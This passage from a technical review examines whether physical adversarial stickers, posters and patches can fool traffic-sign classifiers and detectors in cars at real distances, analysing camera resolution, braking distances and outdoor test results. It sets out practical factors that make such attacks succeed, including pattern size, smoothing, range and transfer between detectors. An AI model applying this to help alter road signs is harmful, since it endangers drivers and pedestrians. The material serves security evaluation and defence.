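The individual stationary results show almost no loss with distance, which makes them more informative than the totals. LISA-CNN's confidence in the wrong label for the poster was 0.86 from 5 feet and 0.78 from 40 feet, both head-on. For the art stickers it rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68. The graffiti stickers failed at five positions, all within 10 feet, and worked at every position from 15 feet outwards. Against GTSRB-CNN, the art stickers failed at three positions, all at an angle and none beyond 15 feet. The missing slanted views at long range make the distant results look slightly better than they should, but the graffiti also failed head-on from 5 feet and succeeded head-on from 40. If the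 sceptics' claim about scale applied to these patterns, the attacks should have been weaker from a distance.

A more recent attack on GTSRB-CNN, the edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* (2025), did succeed less often as the camera moved away. But the test signs were only A4 prints, like those in Lu and colleagues' indoor test.

The faint poster did better than the bold stickers, but this is consistent with the preference for high contrast because the poster could change the whole face of the sign, while the stickers were limited to a few regions. A weak change over a large area can affect a classifier as much as a strong change over a small one.

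Evtimov and colleagues also attacked a right-turn sign, changing only the arrow. The classifier misread the sign from all 15 positions, but gave the attack's target label, stop sign, from only 11. From the other four, its output was usually another warning sign. Counting only the target label understates how often the classifier was wrong.

The drive-by results are a problem for the majority vote too. If the stickers work in 84.8% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, a majority vote over nine frames will be wrong more than 99% of the time. But the percentage doesn't show where the correctly classified frames fell. If most of them came in one unbroken run, a vote would give the right answer over that stretch of road. The test was also small and undemanding, since the team made only two recordings of each sign, on a straight track at city speeds, with a phone instead of a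 car's own camera.

### Small images cropped by hand

Both classifiers take the 32-by-32-pixel images that Lu and colleagues objected to. The attacks worked even though each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of a stop sign 76 cm wide. Having few pixels on the sign therefore does not protect a classifier from a pattern designed with that limit in mind. Whether it would was the main question that the sceptics' argument about resolution had left open. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that future defences "should not rely on physical sources of noise as protection".

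Evtimov and colleagues, however, cropped every image by hand so that the test images would match the ones they had used to compute the pattern. This confirms part of what Lu and colleagues suspected about the cropping.

The team later repeated the test of the art stickers with pseudo-random crops that always contained at least most of the sign. The results separate two kinds of success:

| Classifier | Gave the intended wrong label | Gave any wrong label |
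|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 60% | 100% |

Loose cropping made it harder for an attacker to choose which wrong answer the classifiers gave, but they still rarely gave the right one. The second column matters more for road safety, because a car that reads a stop sign as a yield sign has still missed the stop sign. But Evtimov and colleagues did not report an error rate for clean signs cropped the same way, so the cropping may have caused some of these mistakes.

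LISA-CNN also assigns every image to one of its 17 signs, even when its confidence is low. In four of the 15 stationary views of the art stickers, its top prediction had a confidence below 0.5. A system that ignored such weak predictions would have shown neither the false speed limit nor the stop sign in those views. The team later extended the method to detectors.

The attacks were also white-box, meaning that the attackers had full knowledge of the network they were trying to fool. Evtimov and colleagues left attacks without that access as an open question. They argued that a defender should prepare for the strongest attacker, and that someone who can query a system can usually build a similar model to practise on. White-box testing is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often such stickers would fool a car whose network the attacker has never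 seen.

There is also evidence that these two classifiers were unusually easy to fool. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, noticed that researchers kept testing new attacks on the same two designs. They compared those designs with five general-purpose networks, again at 32 by 32 pixels, using attacks on image files. The general-purpose networks were usually much harder to fool, though somewhat less accurate on clean signs.

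Pavlitska and colleagues then printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and filmed them with a camera that moved towards them from far away. They tested only networks designed for road signs this way. The LISA-CNN design, trained on American signs, gave the intended wrong label in 100% of cases for both a faint and a bold pattern. Trained on German signs, the same design did so in 1.71% of cases for the faint pattern and 39.14% for the bold one. The GTSRB-CNN design, also trained on German signs, did so in 2.71% and 4.62% of cases, far below the 87.5% that Evtimov's team had recorded from a moving car.

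The two teams' attacks differed in ways that could explain some of this gap. Pavlitska and colleagues left out the photographs of real signs, and they list random changes in rotation, saturation, brightness and position, but not size. An attack that never allowed for distance would probably fail as the camera approaches. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure worked every time on the American version of the smaller network. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the smaller American training set. All of these networks received images of the same size, so the number of pixels can't explain the spread from 1.71% to 100%.

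## How many pixels a sign fills and how coarse a pattern must be

In the classifier tests, every crop came out at 32 by 32 pixels. On the road, the number of pixels on a sign depends on the camera and the distance:

pixels on the sign = f × sign width / distance

f = image width / (2 · tan(half the field of view))

The field of view is the horizontal angle the camera captures, and f is the focal length in pixels. More pixels raise f, and a wider view lowers it.

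The number of pixels a sign fills depends on the camera's field of view as well as its resolution. A camera with an image 1280 pixels wide and a 50° view has a focal length f of about 1,372 pixels, so a stop sign 0.76 m wide spans about 21 pixels at 50 m, 35 at 30 m and 104 at 10 m. A camera with three times as many pixels across, 3840, but a 120° view has an f of only about 1,109 pixels, and the same sign at 50 m spans about 17 pixels.

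These illustrative figures assume that the sign faces the camera from the middle of the picture and that the lens keeps straight lines straight. Wide lenses in cars often bend them, which can make the formula quite inaccurate. If the 120° lens gave every degree of the view the same number of pixels, the sign at 50 m would span about 28 pixels instead of 17.

### The cameras in current cars

The 50° camera resembles the main front camera of older Teslas. The enthusiast site TeslaTap lists that camera's view as 50°, alongside a 35° and a 120° camera. Tesla North's *First Look* reports that the older cars record at 1280 by 960 pixels. Newer Teslas have 5-megapixel cameras instead of 1.2-megapixel ones, according to InsideEVs, and their front camera records at 2896 by 1876 pixels.

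Most other carmakers buy their cameras from suppliers, whose documents list a wide range of resolutions and fields of view. For basic driver assistance, Mobileye's *Product Portfolio* (2024) lists a single front camera with 1.7 megapixels and a 100° view or 8 megapixels and a 120° view. Valeo has made 13 million front cameras, and its *Smart Front Camera*, which uses Mobileye's chips, comes with the same two options. Continental sells a 1.7-megapixel camera with 1820 by 940 pixels, a 110° view and a lens it describes as having non-linear distortion. Bosch offers cameras with images 1920 or 3840 pixels wide and views from 30° to 190°.

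A narrow lens makes far more difference than a newer sensor. Sony (2017) announced a car sensor 3849 pixels wide that could capture road signs about 160 m away through a 32° lens. By the formula, a stop sign at that distance spans 32 pixels, the same as in the 50° camera at 33 m. The sensor in Sony (2025) was almost the same width, at 3848 pixels.

The table applies the formula to four combinations. The last column gives the distance at which the sign shrinks to 18 pixels, a size discussed below.

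| Camera | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m | Distance for 18 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 pixels, 50° (like older Teslas) | 21 | 35 | 104 | 58 m |
| 3840 pixels, 120° (like the 8-megapixel wide cameras) | 17 | 28 | 84 | 47 m |
| 1820 pixels, 110° (Continental) | 10 | 16 | 48 | 27 m |
| 3849 pixels, 32° (Sony) | 102 | 170 | 510 | 283 m |

Robotaxi cameras are at the high-resolution end of the range. Waymo (2020) wrote that the long-range cameras on its previous generation of cars could identify stop signs more than 500 m away. Putting even 20 pixels on a sign at that distance takes nearly ten times the magnification of the 50° camera. The current generation uses a 17-megapixel sensor. Waymo says that 5- and 8-megapixel sensors would have required more cameras to cover the same surroundings.

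The term "low-resolution" therefore fits a car whose only front camera is a wide one, especially at 1.7 megapixels, but not a robotaxi or any car with a narrow long-range camera. Suppliers were still listing 1.7-megapixel wide cameras in 2024.

### The sampling limit

A camera needs at least two pixels for each repeat of a striped pattern, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. At 30 m, one pixel of the 50° camera covers 2.2 cm of the sign, so the camera can't record stripes that repeat more often than about every 4.4 cm. If software halves the image's width and height before the network receives it, the limit rises to 8.7 cm. Before any resizing, the limit is 9.4 cm for Continental's camera and 0.9 cm for Sony's sensor behind its 32° lens.

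Two pixels per repeat is the minimum, and even then the pattern can vanish. If the stripes shift by half a pixel, every pixel covers half a light stripe and half a dark one, and the pattern turns flat grey. Stripes finer than this can leave a false, coarser pattern, like the ripples in a photograph of a striped shirt. The false pattern changes with every small movement of the camera, so an attacker could hardly rely on it.

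The limit concerns repeating detail. A single bold sticker narrower than a pixel still registers faintly.

Lenses blur the picture before the sensor samples it. VIA optronics, which makes a 117° camera for uses that include sign recognition, specifies that the centre of the lens preserves at least half the contrast of a pattern with 60 repeats per millimetre on the sensor. With pixels 0.003 mm wide, the size in Bosch's 3-megapixel camera, this pattern repeats every 5.6 pixels. So a lens that only just meets such a specification halves the contrast of a pattern almost three times as coarse as the sampling limit. In the 50° camera, this would be a 12 cm repeat at 30 m. A faint pattern that loses half its contrast may be indistinguishable from noise, though black and white stripes can remain obvious.

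Motion blur follows a different course as the car approaches. For a car driving straight past a sign, the smear across the sign's face is roughly

blur = sideways distance to the sign × speed × exposure time / distance ahead

With a sign 3 m to the side, a speed of 50 km/h and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the smear is 1.4 cm at 30 m and 4.2 cm at 10 m. In the 50° camera, that is less than a pixel at 30 m and nearly six pixels at 10 m. Forward motion therefore removes the most detail at close range, where the sign fills more pixels, and has little effect on a distant sign in daylight. A jolt or a turn blurs a distant sign more. If the camera rotates by 10° per second, the whole picture moves by more than two pixels during the same exposure, whatever the distance. Night exposures are longer, and the blur grows in proportion.

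Carmakers have good reason to reduce that blur, because a sharper picture helps the car read unaltered signs, but it also preserves more of any pattern added to a sign. Sony's 2025 sensor has a capture mode, developed with Mobileye, that reduces the blur by taking images at two different exposures.

Colour patterns must be coarser still. Each two-by-two block of the sensor has only one red and one blue filter, so a pattern that alternates in just red or just blue needs about four pixels per repeat, or 8.7 cm at 30 m in the 50° camera. Sony's 2017 sensor, which has only red and clear elements, would barely register a pattern of greens and blues that give the same reading through the clear elements. Black and white stickers don't have this problem.

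Compression also discards fine detail, but a car's network need not receive compressed images. Bosch's camera heads, for example, output raw data. So compression may affect tests filmed with phones more than it affects cars.

### The distances that matter for braking

Signs too distant for the car to read don't matter to an attacker. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) settled on 18 by 18 pixels as the smallest traffic sign their classifier could still label correctly. Other networks will have other thresholds, but the figure shows roughly how large a sign must appear before an attack on it can matter. In the 50° camera, a sign reaches that size at 58 m.

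The range over which a hiding attack must work ends where the car can no longer stop in time. Not counting any delay before the brakes act, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 m to stop gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 14 m to stop hard, at 7. To make such a car miss a stop sign, the attack has to work from about 58 m down to about 14 m, while the sign's image grows from 18 pixels to 75. A pattern that works only within the last ten metres acts too late, because the car has already had several seconds to see the sign.

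At 80 km/h, a car has to start braking 82 m from a stop sign to stop gently. At that distance, the sign spans 13 pixels in the 50° camera and 6 in Continental's. A car that relied on either camera and a classifier like Zimmer's would recognise even a clean sign too late for a gentle stop. Low resolution may keep a sticker from registering at 82 m, but it also keeps the classifier from recognising the sign.

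### If the camera can read the sign

A camera has to record the strokes of the digits to tell a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. It will then also record stickers as wide as those strokes, because any loss of resolution that removed the stickers would remove the strokes too.

Makers' accounts of what their cameras can read give this argument some support. Mobileye (2024) describes a system with an 8-megapixel camera that reads key phrases on signs, such as a note that a speed limit applies only on weekday mornings. Such notes are usually in much smaller type than the digits of the limit itself. *Tesla's HW3 and HW4 Cameras*, a comparison by the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, found that road signs that people couldn't make out in images from the 1.2-megapixel cameras were easy to read at 5 megapixels.

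If a sign's strokes and the gaps between them are each 4 cm wide, the pattern repeats every 8 cm. By the sampling limit, a sign 76 cm wide must then span 19 pixels to show the pattern. This is close to the 18 pixels that Zimmer and colleagues' classifier needed, although their signs and typefaces varied.

But even if the camera records a sticker, the sticker may not change the network's output. Networks learn from thousands of examples to pick out digits from poor images, and may still recognise a blurred 30 when an equally blurred adversarial pattern has lost its effect. Zimmer and colleagues' own attack suggests that a coarse enough pattern can keep its effect. They shine infrared light, which people can't see but many car cameras can detect, through a printed film onto the sign. The pattern is made of square blocks, each a sixteenth as wide as the classifier's image in their physical tests.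 If the sign fills that image, a block is still slightly wider than a pixel when the sign is 18 pixels wide. They report success rates of up to 100% in these tests, though projecting light onto a whole sign gives the attacker more freedom than placing a few stickers does.

The argument is also weaker for stop signs than for speed limits. Speed limit signs in a given country look alike apart from the number, so the car has to read the digits. A stop sign is the only red octagon on the road, and a detector may recognise it by shape and colour before the letters are legible. A detector that needed only 10 pixels could find the stop sign from 104 m in the 50° camera, but 4 cm stickers with 4 cm gaps would stay below the sampling limit until 55 m. For almost 50 m of road, the car would detect a stop sign without resolving individual stickers, and if it kept that detection from then on, the attack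 would fail.

An attacker can narrow that gap with larger shapes. Stickers 10 cm wide and 10 cm apart come within the sampling limit at 137 m, where the whole sign spans fewer than 8 pixels. Stickers too small to resolve also dilute the red around them, which such a detector would use as part of its evidence. So the sceptics' premise holds for small stickers on stop signs seen from far away, but holds less well as the alterations get larger. Optimising a pattern for many distances also tends to make its shapes larger.

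### Experiments on size and resolution

Few experiments vary resolution while holding the road sign, pattern and distance constant. The closest is probably Lu and colleagues' 2017 comparison of the same videos at low and full resolution. The patterns failed to fool the detectors at either resolution. Most later work varies the size of a patch, which changes several things at once.

*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) has the figures most favourable to the sceptics. Against an object detector, patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels never succeeded more than 50% of the time, while patches of 100 by 100 succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the 50° camera, a whole stop sign is not 60 pixels across until the car is 17 m away, and not 100 pixels until about 10 m. If those thresholds applied to road signs, an attack would have almost no distance in which to work before the car had to brake. But the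 comparison used only eight images, and each patch was meant to work in any scene rather than on one kind of object. Larger patches also filled more of the picture, which may explain their success as much as their extra detail does.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) was better designed to separate these effects because it resized the patch and the background one at a time. However, it covered aerial photography, and its printed patches were not effective.

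A pattern's best size also depends on the size it was designed for. In *Area is all you need* (2023), shrinking a patch made it less effective, but a patch optimised for small sizes did worse when enlarged. A pattern that covered a whole object survived image compression but not resizing. Lu and colleagues had relied on much the same weakness to changes of scale, and this pattern had it even though it matched the best attacks of its time.

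A larger patch can work from farther away. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested printed patches placed under traffic lights outdoors and checked whether a detector still reported a red light. A patch 45 cm wide stopped working as the distance increased, but patches of 60 and 75 cm worked about equally well at every distance tested. Sixty centimetres is most of the width of a stop sign, so a poster could be that large, but a set of stickers probably couldn't.

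Coarser patterns also help at the same physical size. Bagley and colleagues built patches from clusters of same-coloured neighbouring pixels and tested them on life-like cut-outs of people. The clustered patches usually hid the cut-outs better than a standard patch did, across most distances. All the patches became less effective as the camera moved away, and the detector also became less confident about cut-outs with no adversarial patch.

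### Experiments on image processing

Phan and colleagues tested patterns meant to work through only one image processor, and also faint changes to the raw sensor data without that restriction. Unrestricted changes computed for one of two hardware processors succeeded about 94% of the time through that processor, but only 28% or 34% of the time through the other.

The same experiment also tested two simpler processors, one that only filled in the missing colours and one that also smoothed the image. Changes computed for the smoothing processor still worked 94% of the time without smoothing, but changes computed without smoothing worked only 40% of the time once it was added. Designing a perturbation to pass through a filter apparently makes it rely on features that work with or without the filter, and the same logic applies to designing for distance. Because these changes were so faint, the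 percentages are no guide to how well bold stickers on a sign would work.

Attackers have since applied that logic to cameras they don't know. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes two methods, ProjAttacker and Camera-Agnostic Patch, that simulate the image processor while optimising a pattern. Attackers can also exploit blur. The patch in *TPatch* (2024) has no effect until a physical signal aimed at the camera distorts the picture in a particular way, for example by blurring it.

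Exposure also matters. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a patch stopped working once the image became so bright that its light areas clipped to pure white. Car sensors have to handle headlights and low sun, so they are built to avoid clipping and may preserve a pattern that an ordinary camera would wash out.

### Sharp cameras and short distances

Many physical tests photograph signs only from close range, where they still fill many pixels. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars over about 19% of a speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. But the farthest photograph was taken from 4.58 m, where a sign 61 cm wide would span about 183 pixels even in the 50° camera.

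For *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers filmed full-size altered signs from a car, starting about 24 m away. Their recognition software gave the attackers' chosen label in 95.74% of the frames in which it detected an altered traffic sign. Their GoPro recorded video 2704 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the older Teslas' recordings, so the result doesn't show whether the same signs would fool the software at lower resolution.

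In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a patch on an A4 sheet continuously hid a pedestrian from an approaching car's detector, from 4 m away until the car reached the person. An A4 sheet at 4 m looks as wide as a stop sign at about 14 m, which is roughly where a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake hard.

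## Whether altered signs defeat object detectors outdoors

A pattern that survives the camera must still fool a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene. Lu and colleagues expected attacks to fail at this step, and the evidence available in October 2017 supported this view.

Two months later, three of the sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, produced a counterexample in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They printed altered stop signs that fooled a detector in video from a passing car. Only the most extreme of their three patterns worked reliably, and they suggested that poor contrast with the trees behind the sign may have helped. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that even people would find that sign hard to see. If so, the detector may have missed it partly because it was camouflaged. The demonstration still showed that a printed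 sign could fool a detector, and the remaining questions were how large the alteration had to be and from how far away it would work.

### Designing a pattern for a detector

Eykholt and colleagues' earlier stickers had failed against detectors, so they redesigned their method to lower the highest stop-sign score in any of the detector's boxes. The first patterns from the new method failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they had the program place and rotate the sign at random in each round of the optimisation.

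They also replaced the size penalty with one on roughness, called total variation:

TV(δ) = Σ |δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j)| + |δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j)|

Here δ(i, j) is the change to the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A solid black square of 10 by 10 pixels on a white background has 40 such differences, all along its edge. A hundred separate black pixels cover the same area but have 400. The penalty therefore favours solid shapes over speckle. Eykholt and colleagues introduced it because the old penalty gave pixelated patterns that worked less well as the camera moved away, and they found that the smoother patterns worked from farther away.

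A detector also uses the sign's surroundings. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, found that a stop sign was harder to hide outdoors than indoors, and harder to hide with its pole than without. They therefore optimised their patches on street scenes, with the sign placed where one would normally stand. With this change, the patches hid the sign from the detector YOLO v3 in 53% of outdoor frames, up from 31%, and from Faster R-CNN in 67%, up from 43%. A second change made the patches disturb the network's intermediate layers as well as its final output, which raised the YOLO v3 figure to 60%.

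Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, added blur and resolution changes to the simulated views. Their training images mostly showed near views. The sign was 64 to 320 pixels wide in four fifths of the 640-pixel-wide images and 6 to 64 pixels wide in the rest. They used fewer small signs because the optimisation often failed to converge when the sign was small, although including some made the attack stronger at a distance.

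### From the laboratory to the street

Eykholt and colleagues tested a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers on a stop sign. They designed both patterns to fool YOLO v2 only, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, with each figure based on 209 to 249 frames.

| Detector and attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
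|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The attacks' success rates were 13 to 22 percentage points lower outdoors than indoors against the detector they were made for, and 40 to 46 points lower against the other one. Eykholt and colleagues, who built the attack, noticed that it failed in poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, when the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. This is the mechanism the sceptics describe. Eykholt and colleagues thought an attacker might then have to change the sign's outline, for instance with attachments around the edge.

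The Faster R-CNN figures may overstate the attack's success. The detector reported only objects it identified with at least 80% confidence, so a stop sign detected with 75% confidence counted as hidden. YOLO v2's threshold was 10%. Eykholt and colleagues also gave no figures for an unaltered sign in the same conditions, so the alterations may not have caused all of the misses.

A bigger problem is that filming began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign, too close for a car at 50 km/h to stop even with hard braking. The test showed that a printed pattern could fool a detector that searches the scene, but not that it could do so while a car still had room to stop.

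### A drive from 200 feet

Chen and colleagues came much closer to testing a car's real approach to a sign. They attacked Faster R-CNN using expectation over transformation, and changed only the red part of a stop sign so that its white lettering stayed legible. They designed one pattern to make the detector label the sign a person, another to make it label the sign a sports ball, and a third to produce any wrong label. They made a strong and a faint version of each.

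Indoors, they photographed the signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The three strong patterns succeeded from 93%, 93% and 73% of the positions, and the three faint ones from only 13%, 53% and 53%. From 25 feet outwards, the detector was about 95% confident that the faint "person" sign was a stop sign. The faint "sports ball" sign failed at 10 and 15 feet but worked at every position from 20 feet outwards, so the effect of a weak pattern does not necessarily fade steadily with distance.

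For the drive-by test, the researchers placed each strong adversarial sign beside an ordinary stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) away at 5 to 15 mph, recording in 4K with a phone on the windscreen. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame, but recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in only one of 1,217 frames. In about 70% of frames it reported nothing where the altered sign stood, although two of the three patterns were meant to make it detect something else.

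This is the most convincing of the early tests because it included an ordinary sign for comparison. Both signs had the same light, distance, motion and camera, so ordinary detection errors can't explain the difference. The drive also began beyond 58 m, the distance at which a stop sign shrinks to 18 pixels in the 50° camera described earlier. Lu and colleagues had doubted that anyone could make a pattern that works from that distance until the car reaches the sign.

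The test was still easy for the attack in some respects. The car was slow, Chen and colleagues had full access to the detector, and the patterns covered most of the sign. The phone camera also had high resolution. If its field of view was 60°, the sign spanned about 41 pixels at 61 m. The 50° camera would have to be within 25 m to record the sign at that size. The detector may have shrunk the frames first, so the network could have received fewer pixels.

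### Hiding and appearing attacks at a distance

Stickers cover less of a sign than a full printed face does. Zhao and colleagues limited their patches to 20–25% of a real stop sign and filmed it with phones from 5 to 25 m away. Averaged over four angles, the patches hid the sign from YOLO v3 more often at longer range, in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m compared with 70% at 10 to 15 m.

Part of the reason is that the detector gets weaker with distance. It found a clean stop sign in 72% to 93% of frames at 20 to 25 m, depending on the angle, and in nearly every frame closer up. At 20 to 25 m, though, it missed the clean sign in only about 15% of frames on average, compared with 89% for the altered sign.

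Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack used a 60 cm poster designed to make YOLO v3 detect it as a stop sign. It worked in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m on a cloudy day, but on a sunny day it weakened rapidly beyond 15 m. They tried to extend its range by nesting two patterns, a central one for short distances and the whole poster for long ones.

The contrast makes sense if distance removes detail from the sign as well as from the attack. The detector's evidence for a distant sign is already weak, so an attacker hiding the sign only has to push that evidence below the detection threshold. An appearing attack has to supply enough evidence to cross the threshold, and it loses more of that evidence as distance increases. The sceptics' argument therefore fits appearing attacks much better than hiding attacks, although the sceptics mostly had altered stop signs in mind.

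The results of Jia and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. They altered a 40 km/h speed limit sign and attacked YOLO v5 from up to 30 m away, in sun, under cloud and at night. As expected, their appearing attack almost failed beyond 25 m in daylight. But the success rate of their hiding attack also fell to 50% when the sign was seen roughly head-on from 25 to 30 m under cloud. The way they measured success may explain some of that drop. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector found the clean sign and missed the altered one, so the measure can't record a successful attack where the detector can't find the clean sign. The detector's performance on clean signs dropped significantly at about 25 m, which they attributed to the camera's resolution.

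Both teams also filmed from cars. Zhao and colleagues started 25 m away and drove at about 6 and 30 km/h, past the sign on a straight road and round a corner at a crossroads. Their hiding attack worked in 60–75% of frames and their appearing attack in 63–81%, with little difference between the two speeds. Jia and colleagues started 30 m away and drove at 20 to 30 km/h. Their hiding attack worked in 96.5% of frames and their appearing attack in 60.5%. They also tested two attacks that left the sign detected but changed its label. The attack meant to produce any wrong label succeeded in 90.5% of frames, and the one meant to produce a chosen label succeeded in 92.9%.

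The last figure is hard to reconcile with their separate recordings at fixed ranges. With the sign at the usual test height of 1.5 m, the chosen-label attack worked in 54% of frames at 20 to 25 m and 3% at 25 to 30 m. With the sign at 5.5 m, the rates rose to 96% and 57%. For label changes, they counted only frames in which the detector read the clean sign correctly. The hardest distant frames may therefore have contributed little to the drive-by average, which can be high even when the attack rarely works in the first few metres of the approach.

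Successes can also cluster in time. In Zhao and colleagues' outdoor recordings, most styles of patch had a run of 100 consecutive frames, filmed from beyond 10 m, in which the attack worked more than 93% of the time. The detector was therefore wrong almost continuously for over three seconds, even where the success rate for the whole recording was not much above 50%. The exception was patches in a red close to the sign's, which worked in only about 30% of frames outdoors, probably because they were so similar to the background.

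### Logos, custom signs and ribbed plastic

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the highest success rates from a moving car, but against a system that was easier to attack. The system first detected circles with a standard geometric method, not a neural network, and then passed each one to a classifier as a 32 by 32 pixel image, so the attack had to fool only the classifier.

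*DARTS* altered traffic signs, company logos and blank coloured discs so that the classifier would read each as a particular traffic sign. A GoPro behind a car's windscreen filmed the printed versions, 30 inches across, as the car approached from 25 m away at about 16 km/h. The classifier gave the chosen label in 92.8% of frames for the altered traffic signs, 96.5% for the discs and 52.5% for the logos. These percentages exclude frames in which the first stage found no sign. For a logo meant to pass as a traffic sign, such a frame is a failure, so the true rates may be lower. The results are better evidence about small, automatically cropped images than about detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later extended the method to a commercial car.

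Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs that change with the viewing angle. They cut two pictures into strips, interleaved the strips and covered them with ribbed plastic, as on novelty postcards, so that a driver might see one sign while the camera recorded another. Low resolution does not prevent this attack, because the camera records an ordinary, full-size traffic sign.

The viewing angle is a much better defence. Their plastic shows the driver and the camera different pictures only if their lines of sight differ by at least 12.5°. If the camera is 30 cm higher than the driver's eyes, that happens only within about 1.4 m of the sign. From 20 m away the difference is less than 1°, so both see the same picture. The only test was indoors, with a phone held at three heights 1.9 m from the signs.

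### Detectors the attacker has not studied

Nearly all these figures come from white-box attacks. Results on other detectors vary widely and depend as much on the type of attack as on the detector.

Chen and colleagues ran their indoor photographs through seven other detectors. One found a stop sign in only 1 of the 15 photographs of the "person" sign, while another found it in all 15. The sign designed to produce any wrong answer hardly transferred, since all seven recognised it in at least 12 photographs.

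An attack's success against other detectors also depends on the detector used to design it. Patches that Zhao and colleagues built on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58–78% of outdoor frames. Those built on YOLO v3 mostly did so in less than 20% of outdoor frames, although they had mostly exceeded 50% indoors. Moving outdoors and changing the detector each weaken an attack, and together they can make it fail in most frames.

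Jia and colleagues had the best transfer results. Their hiding attack, designed on YOLO v5, worked on four other detectors in 71–98% of frames. Making those detectors misclassify a sign as a chosen wrong speed limit was far harder, succeeding in 59% of frames on one and none on another. The researchers suggest that removing a sign's features is easier than imitating another sign's. But they had trained all five detectors on the same collection of Chinese road signs, which probably gave the detectors some shared weaknesses that a carmaker's detector, trained on different images, might not have.

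A more recent approach is to design one patch against several detectors at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised patches on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight given to each detector as they went. They then pasted the patches into everyday photographs and tested a third detector, SSD, on them. With plain white patches, SSD scored 52.1 out of 100 for accuracy. A patch from an earlier method, trained on YOLO v5 alone, reduced this to 37.5, and the new one reduced it to 32.1. White patches are a useful baseline because covering part of an object makes it harder to detect whatever the pattern.

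This is a real improvement in transfer, but it is weak evidence about road signs outdoors. Zhu and colleagues ran their physical tests on vehicles and people, and published example pictures without success rates, distances or speeds. The newest of their three detectors, YOLO v5, dates from 2020. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) points out that signs may be easier targets than people in one respect, because an attacker can cover the whole face of a stop sign, whereas a patterned garment leaves a person's face, hands and legs visible.

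### What is left of the detector objection

The table compares the outdoor tests on signs. The white-box column gives the range of frame-level success rates across attacks. Every test except the first measured these rates from moving cars.

| Study | Filmed from | Camera | Motion | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 9 m | Not named | Approach, no car | 64–73% | 19–40% |
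| Chen and colleagues | 61 m | Phone, 4K | 8–24 km/h | Almost 100% | 0–100%, indoor photographs |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | 25 m | GoPro, 2704 pixels wide | 16 km/h | 53–97% of detected signs | 33–98% of detected signs, best examples only |
| Zhao and colleagues | 25 m | Phone | 6 and 30 km/h | 60–81% | Mostly under 20%, or 58–78%, for hiding |
| Jia and colleagues | 30 m | Phones | 20–30 km/h | 60–96% | 71–98% for hiding, 0–59% for a chosen label |

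Printed patterns can fool a detector, contrary to the claim that its search of the scene would defeat them. Chen, Zhao and Jia and their colleagues each fooled a learned detector from a moving car, and two of the three teams did so with different kinds of attack. Imprecise bounding boxes and changes in background and size made the patterns harder to design, but not impossible.

The objection is stronger as a claim about how difficult these attacks are. Chen and colleagues' faint patterns mostly failed, as did Zhao and colleagues' red patches on a red sign, so a pattern usually has to be large and obvious to work outdoors. The attacker also needs either the target detector or one that shares its weaknesses. Under those conditions, attacks that hide a sign have a fair chance of transferring between detectors, while attacks meant to make the detector report a particular wrong sign often have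 almost none.

The tests are much less informative about low resolution. Only Chen and colleagues started far enough away to cover the full distance over which a car at 50 km/h would normally detect a stop sign and brake. The other drives began 25 or 30 m from the sign, about where such a car should already be braking gently. The drive-by tests also used phones or an action camera, so none shows how the same signs would affect detection through a 1.7-megapixel wide-angle camera.

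## How robustness is tested outdoors and what test would answer the objection

The outdoor tests on detectors used different starting distances, cameras and ways of counting successes, so comparing their percentages is a poor way to judge the effect of resolution. Because no standard test procedure existed, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the later version of the sticker study on two road-sign classifiers.

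The procedure formalises that study's two stages: photographing the sign from a grid of fixed positions, then driving towards it. It repeats both with a clean sign. The grid shows where an attack works and where it fails. The drive adds vibration, motion blur and changing light.

### Counting against a clean sign

To exclude a model's ordinary errors, Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only where the model also read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle:

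success rate = Σ 1{ f(A(c)) = y* and f(c) = y } / Σ 1{ f(c) = y }

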